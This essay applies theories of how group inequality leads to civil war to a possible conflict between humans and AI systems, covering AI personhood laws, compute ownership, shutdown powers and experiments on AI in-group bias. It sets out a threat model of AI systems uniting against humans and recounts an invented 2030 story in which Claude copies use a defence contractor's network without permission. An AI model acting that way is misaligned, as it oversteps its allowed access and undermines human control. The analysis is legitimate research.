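A group with rich members who can pay and poor members who can fight still needs a reason to go to war, and most groups that seem to have a reason never do. Cederman and colleagues linked inequality to war with a theory of how grievances form and lead to action. People see themselves as members of a group, compare its position with that of another group, judge the difference unjust and organise to change it. They are likely to turn to violence only if peaceful methods fail, which is common because governments seldom give up power willingly. If any of these steps is missing, a large inequality can last for generations without a war. The same steps would have to occur before an unequal split of compute or control led to conflict between humans and AI systems.

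### From a shared identity to a sense of injustice

People cannot resent a gap between two groups unless they feel they belong to one of them. The psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner argued that once people identify with a group, merely being aware of another can make them compete with it, even when there is nothing to compete for. Competition for something scarce, such as wealth, power or prestige, makes hostility between the groups worse.

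*Poor Prospects—Not Inequality—Motivate Political Violence* (Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen, 2022) quotes a standard account from psychology, in which people compare themselves with others, conclude that they or their group are worse off, and become angry because they think this is unfair. Many people never become angry, because they accept their lower position as appropriate. The political scientist Roger Petersen describes the political form of this anger as resentment at being dominated by a group that has no right to be on top. He thinks it grows out of everyday experience of who gives orders and who obeys.

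Sakstrup and Bartusevičius studied survey answers from more than 37,000 Africans. People who thought the government treated their group unfairly were more likely to approve of political violence, to be willing to take part and to have taken part. Those who thought their group was poorer were not more likely to support violence, and were less likely to have taken part, perhaps because they doubted they could win. The need for a sense of injustice would explain this difference, but the wording of the questions may explain part of it. The violence was mainly against the government, and the question about injustice asked about treatment by the government, while the question about economic conditions blamed nobody.

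Laboratory experiments suggest that a disadvantage can provoke hostility even when nobody is to blame for it. In *Relative deprivation and intergroup competition*, members of two groups could contribute to a pool used for competing with the other group. Members of a group that had fallen behind contributed substantially more, whether the other group or bad luck had caused the setback. Their contributions narrowed the gap but left the two groups with less in total. The participants gave up only a little money, however, so a sense of injustice may still be necessary before people risk their lives.

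### Losing ground and being behind

Ted Gurr defined relative deprivation as the gap between what people believe they are entitled to and what they think they can get and keep. It differs from horizontal inequality, though the two are easily confused, because people may base their expectations on their own past or on an ideal as well as on what another group has. Gurr thought that people who live with the same disadvantage for a long time lower their expectations to match, so he considered changes more dangerous than stable inequality. He described three such changes, which he called decremental, aspirational and progressive deprivation.

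The table gives an example of each, plus a case of stable poverty and a setback for a rich person. The last column compares each person's final income with that of a group whose members earn 30.

| Situation | Expected and received at first | Expected later | Received later | Shortfall from expectations | Gap from the group on 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable poverty | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
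| Loss (decremental) | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rising hopes (aspirational) | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Progress that stalls (progressive) | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Loss by a rich person (decremental) | 40 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 |

The person in stable poverty is far behind the other group but not deprived in Gurr's sense, while the rich person is deprived without being behind. Siroky, Warner and colleagues (2020) compared relative deprivation and horizontal inequality using worldwide data in *Grievances and rebellion* and found them only weakly correlated. They conclude that the two capture distinct aspects of grievance, so a study that measures only one cannot rule out the other.

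Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen tested which kind of deprivation is associated with political violence, using a survey of 51,587 people in 34 African countries. Respondents compared their living conditions with those of other people in their country, with their own a year earlier, and with what they expected a year later. About 2.9 per cent said they had used force or violence for a political cause in the past year, and another 6.6 per cent said they would if they had the chance.

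Only the expectation of loss was consistently related to violence. People who expected their living conditions to become much worse had a 5.7 per cent predicted chance of having taken part in violence, compared with 2.4 per cent for people who expected them to become much better. The predicted chances of being willing to take part were 10.3 and 6.0 per cent. Feeling worse off than others was unrelated to having taken part, and its weak link with willingness was no longer significant once the model included expected loss.

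Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen explain this with prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. People tend to play safe when they stand to gain something but gamble to avoid a loss, and rebellion is such a gamble. This would help explain Stewart's observation that a richer group sometimes starts the violence because it fears losing what it has. It also fits the finding by Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min that groups that had recently lost political power were over-represented in civil conflicts, even more than groups that simply lacked it. The Tamils in Sri Lanka and the northerners in Côte d'Ivoire had both lost ground before their wars.

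The survey asked people to compare themselves with other individuals, so its null result on inequality is not direct evidence against a role for horizontal inequality. Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen found that grievances about one's group were also associated with violence. Taking part in violence could also cause pessimism rather than result from it, since someone who has just fought the police has good reason to expect a bad year. The result for willingness to use violence is less open to this objection because it excludes everyone who reported violence in the past year.

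### What people believe about the gap

Ordinary people judge inequality by what they see and hear, and may reach different conclusions from researchers who measure it. In *Seeing is not believing* (2013), Arnim Langer and Smedts compared perceived and measured inequality in 19 African countries and found that perceptions of economic inequality could differ substantially from the measured gaps. Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen report that the correlation was negative. They also describe a study of five African countries by Langer and Satoru Mikami, in which some groups wrongly believed they were the worst off and others overestimated their position.

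Rustad (2016), in *Socioeconomic Inequalities and Attitudes toward Violence*, surveyed people in the Niger Delta, Nigeria's main oil region, where an insurgency broke out in the 2000s. The survey found little correlation between actual and perceived inequality, and perceived inequality better predicted whether people accepted violence. Poorer individuals were more accepting of violence than richer ones, but relatively privileged groups were more accepting than poorer groups. In the areas that produce oil, poorer groups were the more accepting ones. Perhaps poverty seems unjust there because people living near oil wells can see wealth leaving their land.

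Carlo Koos's opinion poll in the same region, reported in *Which Grievances Make People Support Violence against the State?*, supports that reading. People were more likely to support violence if they thought the oil revenue was shared unfairly or if oil production had destroyed their livelihood.

However, *Oil and the Propensity to Armed Struggle in the Niger Delta Region* found that although grievances were widespread, neither their level nor their usual causes seemed strong enough to make people inclined to rebel. The gains or losses people expected from joining mattered more. This is compatible with Rustad and Koos's findings, because they asked about approval of violence, and many people approve of a rebellion they would never join.

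It is puzzling that measured inequality predicts civil war if people perceive inequality so poorly. One possible reason is that a rebellion needs few people. Only about one in 35 respondents in the survey of 34 countries had used political violence, so the average opinion in a group may matter less than the opinions of a small minority. Leaders may also be better informed than their followers. Politicians know, for example, when they have lost a cabinet post. Or measured inequality may cause war without any resentment, for example because poor people can be recruited for little pay or because concentrated wealth gives elites something to fight over. The surveys do not show which explanation is right. They cast doubt on the idea that income gaps lead to war through ordinary people's resentment, but not on the finding that income gaps and war are correlated.

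### Organisation and blocked channels

Even a group angry enough to fight must solve the collective-action problem. Cederman and colleagues think that scholars have exaggerated this problem in civil wars. Staying at home is not always safer than joining, since armies often kill civilians and rebels may punish people who refuse to help. Ethnic groups also have networks of relatives, neighbours and worshippers that leaders can use to recruit people and keep them loyal. In *The Perfect Storm*, a study of 186 groups in 93 countries, David Siroky found that relative deprivation and the ability to mobilise each predicted more violence when the other was greater.

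An organised group can strike or demonstrate instead of fighting. Solveig Hillesund examined this choice worldwide in *Choosing tactics* (2023). Political disadvantage raised the risk of nonviolent conflict among economically advantaged groups and the risk of violence among economically disadvantaged ones. The pattern was strongest in authoritarian countries and where the government had no policies to reduce the disadvantage. Hillesund attributes this difference between groups to leverage. If the people who run a country's ports and banks stop work, the government has to respond, but it can ignore a strike by subsistence farmers. This may be one reason studies that pool rich and poor groups find no consistent link between inequality and protest.

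People also seem less hostile when they have seen political change. *Inter-Ethnic Hostility and Mobility of Political Power* (Mikami, 2014) found that in sub-Saharan Africa, perceived inequality went with hostility between groups mainly in countries where power never changed hands, and found no such link where people had experienced power-sharing or a change of government. *Explaining Support for Political Violence* (Dyrstad and Hillesund, 2020) used a 2016 survey of people in Guatemala, Nepal and Northern Ireland. It found that support for violence rose with grievance and fell with political efficacy, the belief that one can influence politics. All three places had already had armed conflicts, so people's answers may partly reflect those conflicts.

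Opening a closed system can be risky too. *Relative Deprivation* recounts Alexis de Tocqueville's observation that revolutions tended to come when governments were easing their oppression. People put up with hardship that seems inevitable, but find it intolerable once they can imagine an escape. The most dangerous situation may therefore be when people have reason to hope for change but cannot get it peacefully.

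### Are grievances too common to matter?

In 1972 the sociologists David Snyder and Charles Tilly argued that every society contains frustrated people, so nobody could predict collective violence from hardship. They thought it depended on whether people had the resources and organisation to act. Collier and Hoeffler made a similar argument three decades later, adding that people may often imagine or exaggerate their grievances. In *The Bottom Billion* (2007), Collier wrote that he had come to distrust rebels' talk of grievances as self-serving. Laitin argued in the same year that ethnic grievances are common but usually latent, and that only the factors that turn them into violence can explain why violence occurs.

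This argument is right that common conditions make poor predictors, but a poor predictor can still be a necessary cause. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 groups have a serious grievance and 100 have the opportunity to rebel. If grievance and opportunity are unrelated, 50 groups have both. If only groups with both go to war, and one in ten of them does, there are five wars. That is 5 per cent of the groups with an opportunity and 1 per cent of the groups with a grievance. Opportunity looks five times as important because it is rarer, even though removing either condition would prevent every war.

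Cederman and colleagues reply that inequality between groups does vary and that it predicts war. They also reject the sharp division between grievance and opportunity, because a sense of injustice gives people a motive to rebel and also makes rebellion easier by helping leaders recruit.

Their reply is open to challenge because they measured inequality, not grievance. Collier and Hoeffler could answer that poor groups fight more because their young men have little to lose. That answer, like the explanation from geography, would not account for rich groups that rebel or for the effect of political exclusion. Siroky's finding suggests that the dispute is partly mistaken, since deprivation and the capacity to act each mattered more when the other was present. Opportunity probably explains much of why rebellion is rare, and a group's position helps explain which groups rebel.

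### Slavery

The theory should also explain why some of the most extreme inequalities in history led to few wars. In *Can horizontal inequalities be overcome?*, Stewart gives the inequalities between black and white people and between women and men as examples of horizontal inequality, and traces the poverty of black Americans back to slavery. In 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States. By law they were property, owned nothing and could not vote, so economic and political inequality coincided almost perfectly. Yet the country's largest slave revolts involved only a few hundred people. Nat Turner's rebellion in Virginia in 1831 killed about 55 white people, and local militias crushed it within days.

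Enslaved people had a sense of injustice. Many ran away despite savage punishments, and some who escaped wrote books about what they had suffered. The American Civil War came close to testing what had kept more of them from fleeing or fighting. When the Union army came within reach, hundreds of thousands of people fled to it, and about 180,000 black men, many of them formerly enslaved, served in its ranks. Their grievance was no greater than before, but they now had an army to protect and arm them.

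Enslaved people in the American South therefore had a grievance but lacked the organisation to act on it. Southern laws restricted their meetings, travel and education, and armed patrols enforced these laws. White people also outnumbered enslaved people in the slave states by about two to one. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, enslaved people outnumbered white people by more than ten to one, and the French Revolution had divided the free population. The revolt that began there in 1791 ended with the independence of Haiti in 1804.

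In Jamaica in 1831, the Baptist deacon Samuel Sharpe used religious meetings to plan a strike, which became a revolt of tens of thousands. Many who joined believed that Britain had already freed them and their owners were withholding that freedom, which fits Tocqueville's observation about hope.

The history of slavery supports Tilly's view that grievance alone does not produce revolt. It also shows that peace is poor evidence of contentment. The theory predicts violence when people have no peaceful way to seek change, but the force that denied enslaved people any peaceful way also kept them from organising.

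### Caste and other ranked groups

The political scientist Donald Horowitz distinguished ranked from unranked ethnic groups in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985). In a ranked system, class and ethnicity coincide, so one group as a whole ranks above the other. In an unranked system, the groups exist side by side, each with its own elite and poor. In the example of a hundred incomes, the fully sorted society is ranked and the evenly mixed one is unranked.

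Stewart's consistency hypothesis implies that ranked societies are more dangerous than unranked ones. But Horowitz thought ranked systems could be stable for a long time, because force and customs of deference hold them together. When they break down, a social revolution may follow, since the lower group can hardly improve its position without overturning the whole order. Unranked groups are more likely to compete for control of the state.

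The two views are easier to reconcile if the lower group's main obstacle is a lack of leaders. In Stewart's theory, conflict requires both aggrieved leaders and aggrieved followers, and a strict ranked system gives the lower group few chances to produce leaders. Esteban and Ray's model also requires rich members to pay for a conflict, and the lower group in such a system has none. In Rwanda under Belgian rule, Tutsis held nearly all the chiefs' posts. By the 1950s, Catholic schools and seminaries had produced a small educated Hutu elite. Some of its members published a manifesto against Tutsi dominance in 1957, Hutus rose up in 1959, and the Tutsi monarchy had ended by 1961.

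Unlike Rwanda's system of two ranks, India's caste system has many. The Dalits, once called untouchables, are at the bottom and make up about a sixth of the population. Higher castes traditionally barred them from entering temples, using shared wells and owning land. Anthropologists have long disagreed about whether Dalits ever accepted this order or merely complied because they depended on higher castes for work.

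In either case, comparison between castes did not divide India into two camps. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, called caste a system of graded inequality. Nearly every caste had another below it, and so had something to lose if the ranking disappeared. Castes often tried to raise their own rank by adopting the customs of those above them, instead of joining with those below to abolish the ranking. Comparison therefore failed to produce a shared grievance, and the lack of a common opponent also made it hard for people to organise.

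Since 1950 India has also had better peaceful channels for grievances. The constitution banned untouchability and reserved seats in parliament for Dalits, and a party led by Dalits has governed Uttar Pradesh, the largest state. Even so, members of higher castes have often attacked Dalits, and Maoist rebels have recruited Dalits.

### Women and men

No country has had a civil war between women and men, even though women are underrepresented in government. They are about half of the world's population, but by UN Women's count they held only about 23 per cent of cabinet posts in 2025. Langer's measure divides a group's share of posts by its share of the population, which gives women a score of just under 0.5. Northerners in Côte d'Ivoire had almost the same score in 1998, four years before their rebellion.

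This is mainly because women seldom treat men as an opposing side. Sex cuts across almost every other division, because every class, region, religion and ethnic group has both women and men. In most households, women and men also share money, children and relatives, so a woman whose husband loses his job becomes poorer too. When women fight in civil wars, they fight alongside men of their own group against other women and men. Women's reluctance to use violence is only a small part of the explanation. In the survey by Bartusevičius and van Leeuwen, the predicted chance of having used political violence was 2.9 per cent for women and 3.7 per cent for men.

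The first link therefore fails. Everyone knows their sex, but it rarely outweighs family, class or religion when people choose sides in a war. Organising would also be difficult, since members of a rebel movement could hardly keep secrets from the people they live with.

Women who have organised as women have mostly used peaceful methods. British suffragettes were an exception. After Parliament repeatedly refused women the vote, they turned to arson and bombs, mainly against property, until the First World War began. For one day in 1975, about 90 per cent of women in Iceland refused to work, cook or look after children, and much of the country came to a halt. Parliament passed an equality law the following year. Men depended on women's work, which gave women the kind of leverage that Hillesund associates with nonviolent conflict.

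## Rights, compute and control: how unequal humans and AI systems are

Women and men share homes, money and children, so they rarely fight each other as groups. Humans and AI systems do not share property in this way. An AI system cannot own a house or the chips it runs on, and the humans and companies that own those chips can switch it off. This inequality is clearly large, but it may or may not be a horizontal inequality in Stewart's sense.

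### Are AI systems a group that can be worse off?

Stewart compares groups whose boundaries are hard to cross. The boundary between humans and AI systems is as hard to cross as any, since no human can become an AI system. But her definition also requires the groups to be culturally defined. AI systems come from competing developers, do unrelated jobs and may have no sense of belonging together. However, Stewart accepts that outsiders can impose a boundary, and several American legislatures have written the one between humans and AI systems into law.

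A more basic objection is that a tool cannot be disadvantaged. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Oklahoma legislator Cody Maynard as saying that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". We don't call it inequality when a carpenter owns a house and a hammer does not. The gap is a disadvantage to AI systems only if they have interests of their own and the goods they lack matter to those interests. People disagree about both conditions.

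Much of the argument is about consciousness. In a 2020 survey cited in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), 50 per cent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 22 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some inner experience within a decade. According to the same essay, no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory.

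In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) set a stricter test for human-like rights, which they think require a single subject of experience that lasts over time and can feel pleasure and pain. In their view, current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and even a conscious AI system would lack the kind of consciousness these rights require if it worked as a swarm of copies.

Others think consciousness is unnecessary. *Artificial Persons* (2026) starts from the political philosopher John Rawls, who described persons as having the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. An AI system could in principle have both capacities without feeling anything, and would then count as a person in Rawls's political sense.

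Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, leave the moral question aside. They argue that AI agents already pursue goals that nobody fully controls, and that pursuing any goal takes money, energy and above all compute. On this view, a lack of compute can affect what an AI system does even if the system is not wronged by it. The gap in compute is therefore relevant to conflict, whether or not it is unjust and whether or not AI systems would resent it.

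### Legal status

The law recognises both natural persons, who are human beings, and juristic persons, such as companies, which have some of the same rights for practical reasons. As Hoel and Aguirre recount, scholars traditionally credit the idea of juristic persons to Pope Innocent IV, whose commentary of 1250 explained how a monastery could hold rights although it had no soul.

At least four American states deny AI systems personhood of either kind, and others have considered doing so.

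| State | What the measure does | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, the environment and inanimate objects | Enacted 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies AI personhood | Enacted 2023 |
| Utah | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood | Enacted 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" in state law | Enacted April 2026 |
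| Ohio | Bars AI from owning property, marrying or leading a company | Pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Confirms that AI is not a person | Proposed September 2026 |
| Delaware | Lets an AI agent manage a company | Draft in November 2026 |

The wording of the laws varies. Utah's law defines legal personhood to include the rights of "a person other than an individual", so it rules out company-like status as well as human-like status (Utah Legislature, 2024). Tennessee changed a definition that applies throughout its code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The Ohio bill is more detailed, and would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from bearing liability or owning property (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*).

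Several sponsors were more concerned with human responsibility than with AI systems. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that the Kentucky bill would also stop defendants from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Oklahoma's House passed Maynard's bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, partly to keep companies from blaming their software for accidents. The bill seems to have gone no further, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) quoted Maynard in June as hoping to bring back some of his ideas.

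Not every legislature had AI mainly in mind. In Washington State, a legislator introduced a bill against nonhuman personhood after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to a river. His bill lists AI alongside weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. Such laws separate humans and companies from AI systems, rivers and animals, rather than only humans from AI systems.

By contrast, a draft Delaware bill dated 2 June, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company" with an AI agent as its manager. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) explain in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that the company could hold property, take on obligations, sue and be sued, all at the agent's direction. Both have a stake in the plan, since John Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership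 developing it and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

The agent would own nothing. The company would own the property, and the profits would go to the company's single owner, which must be a human or an ordinary Delaware company, partnership or trust. One AI company could not own another. The agent would, however, have something like a person's responsibility, because the draft presumes that the agent intends the foreseeable results of its actions and knows whatever it can work out from its training.

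Hoel and Aguirre argue that Delaware's plan would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation. The agent would have a corporation's power to run a business, but a manager that can neither keep the profits nor choose the owner has much less than a shareholder does. The plan is also uncertain. *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee requested documents about it in October. Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

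AI agents can exercise some authority over people without having personhood. Quinn describes Andon Market, an experimental shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, chooses stock and hires staff.

Cultural status, the last of Stewart's four dimensions, has at least a faint parallel in the treatment of AI systems. In April 2026 the Delaware General Assembly (2026) barred any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using the titles of doctor, physician or surgeon. A human group would probably take such a rule as an insult, but the more obvious purpose of this one is to let patients know who is treating them.

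### Compute

For AI systems, compute is the closest equivalent to land or income, but they own none of it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The estimate uses chips' top speeds to convert them into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100, and it misses some owners.

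The owners of AI chips do not always decide how they are used. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the leading AI models, depend almost entirely on the large owners for compute, but they choose which models to train and run on the chips they rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore tracks developers' use of compute separately from ownership.

AI systems also make some decisions about how to allocate computing. Arbel and colleagues mention the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which can split a complex task among up to 100 subordinate agents and so decides how much computing each part receives. But a person or company sets the model's overall budget and can withdraw it.

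Most humans have no such power either. Someone may own a small part of Microsoft through a pension fund but have no say in what its data centres run. Anyone with money can rent some computing time, but only a few people control enough of it to train a leading model.

### Shutting down, copying and retraining

Whoever holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy the model, retrain it or stop running it. Developers hold the weights of most leading models. Customers can start or end a conversation but usually cannot alter the model. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy and retrain those models. These powers are therefore more widely spread than ownership of chips, but only humans and human organisations hold them by right.

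Delaware's draft would require each applicant to the trial to swear that it has the technical ability to terminate its AI agent when the trial ends, or sooner if officials suspend or revoke its permission. The state could also ask a court to dissolve the company.

AI agents can start and stop other AI agents, as Kimi K2.5 does with its subordinates. AI systems therefore have some of the everyday control over other AI systems, although a human can overrule them.

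It is even harder to say whether such control harms an AI system than whether a lack of property does. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) asks whether destroying an AI system that matters morally would be comparable to killing an animal, and what it would mean to switch one off temporarily or run two copies. Training might be like forcing someone to change, or like bringing up a child. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is permissible to create AI systems that are willing servants.

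The powers to pause, copy and restart AI systems differ from the goods in Stewart's theory, which can be divided more equally between groups. Northerners in Côte d'Ivoire had fewer cabinet posts than other Ivorians, and a fairer government could have given them more. No human can be paused, copied and restarted, so there is no human level of protection from copying to compare with that of AI systems.

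### One hundred humans and one hundred AI agents

Imagine a population of 100 humans and 100 AI agents. All the humans have legal rights and none of the agents do. Two rival developers, X and Y, each have half of the humans as customers and run half of the agents. Five humans control all the compute. The following scores on Selway's cross-cuttingness index show how much the human/AI divide cuts across the divisions by legal rights, developer and control of compute.

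| Division | 100 humans | 100 AI agents | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rights | 100 with, 0 without | 0 with, 100 without | 0 |
| Developer | 50 with X, 50 with Y | 50 with X, 50 with Y | 1 |
| Control of compute | 5 with, 95 without | 0 with, 100 without | 0.84 |

Rights coincide completely with the human/AI line, and the choice of developer is independent of it. The score for compute needs more explanation. If control of compute had nothing to do with being human, the expected numbers would be 2.5 humans and 2.5 agents with control, and 97.5 of each without. Every observed number differs from the expected one by 2.5, so

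χ² = 2 × (2.5²/2.5) + 2 × (2.5²/97.5) = 5.13

and the index is 1 − √(5.13/200), or 0.84.

The score of 0.84 for compute is the lowest possible with these totals, although a score that high suggests that control of compute mostly cuts across the human/AI line. All five members of the population who control compute are human, so no rearrangement could make the overlap stronger. The score is still high because only 5 per cent of the humans control compute, and the other 95 humans, like the AI agents, control none.

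Sharing compute more widely among humans would lower the index. It would be 0.42 if 50 humans controlled compute and 0 if all 100 did, as it is for rights. A fairer division among humans would therefore make control of compute follow the human/AI divide more closely, unless AI agents also received a share.

Compute is almost as unequally distributed among the humans alone as among all 200 humans and AI systems. If the five divide it equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.95 for the humans and 0.975 for all 200.

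Cederman and colleagues' measure, [ln(g/G)]², does not work here. The humans' average is twice the overall average, which gives them a score of 0.48, but the agents' average is 0, which has no logarithm. The low ratio, G/g, fails too because it would require dividing by 0. Even if the agents controlled 1 per cent of the compute, their average would be a fiftieth of the overall average and their score would be 15.3. The coefficient from the study of civil wars would then multiply their odds of conflict by about 300 billion. The formula was fitted to ethnic groups that all had some income, so it is not useful for a group with almost none.

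### How many AI systems are there?

The example assumes that it is clear what counts as one AI agent. Arbel and colleagues show why this can be hard to decide with an invented story set in 2030. A Claude app offers to speed up a user's internet connection, and the user accepts. Claude then starts 17 copies of itself, which consult a GPT-7 service and a cluster of small Qwen models. At some point, the home network begins using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, the Qwen models no longer exist. The Claudes could be counted as one agent, because they began as identical copies, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory.

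*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises several possible answers distinguished by the philosopher David Chalmers. The unit could be the model, the copy running on particular hardware, the "thread" of a single conversation, or a "virtual instance" that persists from one conversation to the next. Chalmers prefers the virtual instance when only one model is involved, and the thread when several models take turns but seem to the user to be one speaker.

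Suppose the 100 agents are copies of just two models, one from each developer, and each copy is holding 1,000 conversations. The table shows how the choice of unit affects the index. The last column shows how AI systems would score on Langer's measure of political inclusion, where 1 is a proportional share, if they held a tenth of the seats on some governing board.

| What counts as one AI system | Number | Index for rights | Index for compute | Score on Langer's measure |
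|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | 0 | 0.97 | 5.1 |
| Running copy | 100 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.2 |
| Conversation | 100,000 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.1 |

No AI system has any rights, so the result for rights is the same whether one counts models, copies or conversations. The index for compute changes only moderately. But on Langer's measure, the same seat makes AI systems heavily over-represented if one counts models, and severely under-represented if one counts copies or conversations. Any per-head measure has this problem, and so does any claim that AI systems deserve a proportional share of something. A developer with spare compute can also double the number of copies in minutes, whereas human groups grow over decades.

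One way to narrow the choice is to count only systems that look like minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) defines digital minds by traits that observers can check, because it is easier to tell which systems seem to matter morally than which actually do. This definition would exclude many simple programs, but it would not settle whether two identical copies are one mind or two.

Arbel and colleagues would count AI systems by their goals. For legal purposes, they want units with stable and coherent aims, because a penalty deters only an agent whose plans it disrupts. A swarm built from three companies' models might be one unit by this standard, while two copies of the same model with opposing tasks would be two. Counting by goals suits a theory of conflict better than counting hardware or conversations, since sides in a conflict also form around aims. The relevant groups might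 then be mixed teams of AI systems, or of humans and AI systems, instead of all AI systems together.

### Which divisions follow the human/AI line

Legal personhood and property ownership are limited to humans, apart from companies, which are legal persons without being human. The human side also holds all the legal authority to shut down, copy and retrain AI systems. These inequalities are consistent in Stewart's sense, because the same group lacks rights, property and power.

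Only humans control compute and the leading models, but the great majority of humans control neither. The sharper division is between a small number of people at a few companies and everyone else, human or AI. If Siroky and Hechter are right that inequality within groups makes conflict between them less likely, this division should favour disputes among humans over a dispute between humans and AI systems.

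Many other divisions cut across the one between humans and AI systems. Google's staff and its models are on the same side in its competition with OpenAI, the American and Chinese armies can each use AI systems against the other, and a shopkeeper's pricing agent helps the shopkeeper compete with the shop next door. An AI system's work usually ties it to particular humans, and any interests it may have could depend more on those humans' success than on the position of AI systems elsewhere.

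## Would AI systems hold the inequality as a shared grievance?

Anyone who expects AI systems to turn against humans as a group must explain why they would do so despite their ties to particular developers and users. One way to argue for it is to follow the steps by which, in Cederman and colleagues' account, inequality leads to civil war:

1. The gap between humans and AI systems is large and runs one way.
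2. AI systems have lasting goals that the gap frustrates.
3. They class themselves with other AI systems rather than with a developer, a user or a country.
4. They compare themselves with humans and judge the gap unjust.
5. They can organise.
6. They have no peaceful means of redress.

If all six premises are true, AI systems share a grievance against humans, and the human/AI line becomes the dominant division.

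Humans clearly have more legal rights than AI systems and more authority over shutdown. AI systems also have no peaceful means of redress at present, since none can go to court on its own behalf. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have modelled this situation as a game. The other four premises are claims about how AI systems behave, and the argument needs all of them. If each had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all four being true would be one in 16. But the premises are probably related, since a system with lasting goals has more reason to organise, so the chance could be higher.

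### Goals that outlast a task

Most AI agents get their goals from an instruction and stop when they finish the task. Suppose a company's agent checks invoices every night, using an hour of computing that the company supplies. The agent owns no compute, but owning some would not help it check the invoices. It resembles the person in stable poverty in Gurr's scheme, who has far less than other people but receives what he expects. The inequality can even help an agent reach its goal. For example, an agent that tries to win customers for Google does better if Google keeps its chips.

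On the other side, Arbel and colleagues argue that any goal takes compute, and that an agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, never has enough. Goals and attitudes can also outlast a session. Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026) explain in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* that agents often write notes on what they have learned, which agents read in later sessions. Training also gives a model tendencies that all its copies share. The premise looks doubtful for the invoice checker, but more plausible for an agent that runs for months with a broad aim and its own memory.

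### Whom an AI system counts as "us"

Most AI agents run on language models, which learn from human writing and have picked up group bias from it. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko et al., 2024) tested 77 of these models by having them complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had not been further trained as assistants praised the "we" group and disparaged others, and some of the assistant models did too. But the models had learned mostly from human writing, so "we" probably meant a human group.

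Henri Tajfel's experiments put people into meaningless groups and let them divide rewards between members. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 64 agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent picked one of 13 ways to allocate points between two recipients, with lower-numbered options favouring the first recipient. In one version, option 1 gave 19 points to a member of the agent's own group and took 14 from a member of the other group, while option 7, the neutral choice, took 2 from each.

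The researchers varied how much the other recipient lost for each point the favoured one gained. They also ran the test with two kinds of rival group, one made up of AI agents and one they described as entirely human. The table gives the average option chosen.

| Loss to the other recipient per point gained | Both recipients from own group | One recipient from a rival AI group | One recipient from a human group |
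|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half a point | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents favoured their own group over other AI agents, especially when this did the others little harm, but they treated humans almost neutrally. The premise requires the reverse. The bias could return when agents doubted that the humans were real, which is the finding the paper's title refers to. But an agent that disadvantages a human because it mistakes them for a rival program has not sided with AI systems against humans. The instructions also described every agent as a pupil at a boarding school, so it is unclear whether the agents were acting as AI systems.

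The agents in that experiment gave up nothing by favouring their own group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models both when favouritism meant giving up points and when it did not. When agents split ten points between a member of each group and could keep none, they typically gave their own side about 6 points more than the other, even though only a label distinguished the groups. When they could keep points for themselves, the difference fell to about 2.

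What the agents had seen had a stronger effect on favouritism. After ten rounds in which members of each group had dealt with one another, most models favoured their own side by several more points. When Chen wrote histories by hand in which the agent's group had treated everyone equally, favouritism nearly disappeared. It reversed when the histories showed the group favouring outsiders. After ordinary rounds, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Opus 5.5 also split them evenly. But Astra took sides after reading a history of strong favouritism.

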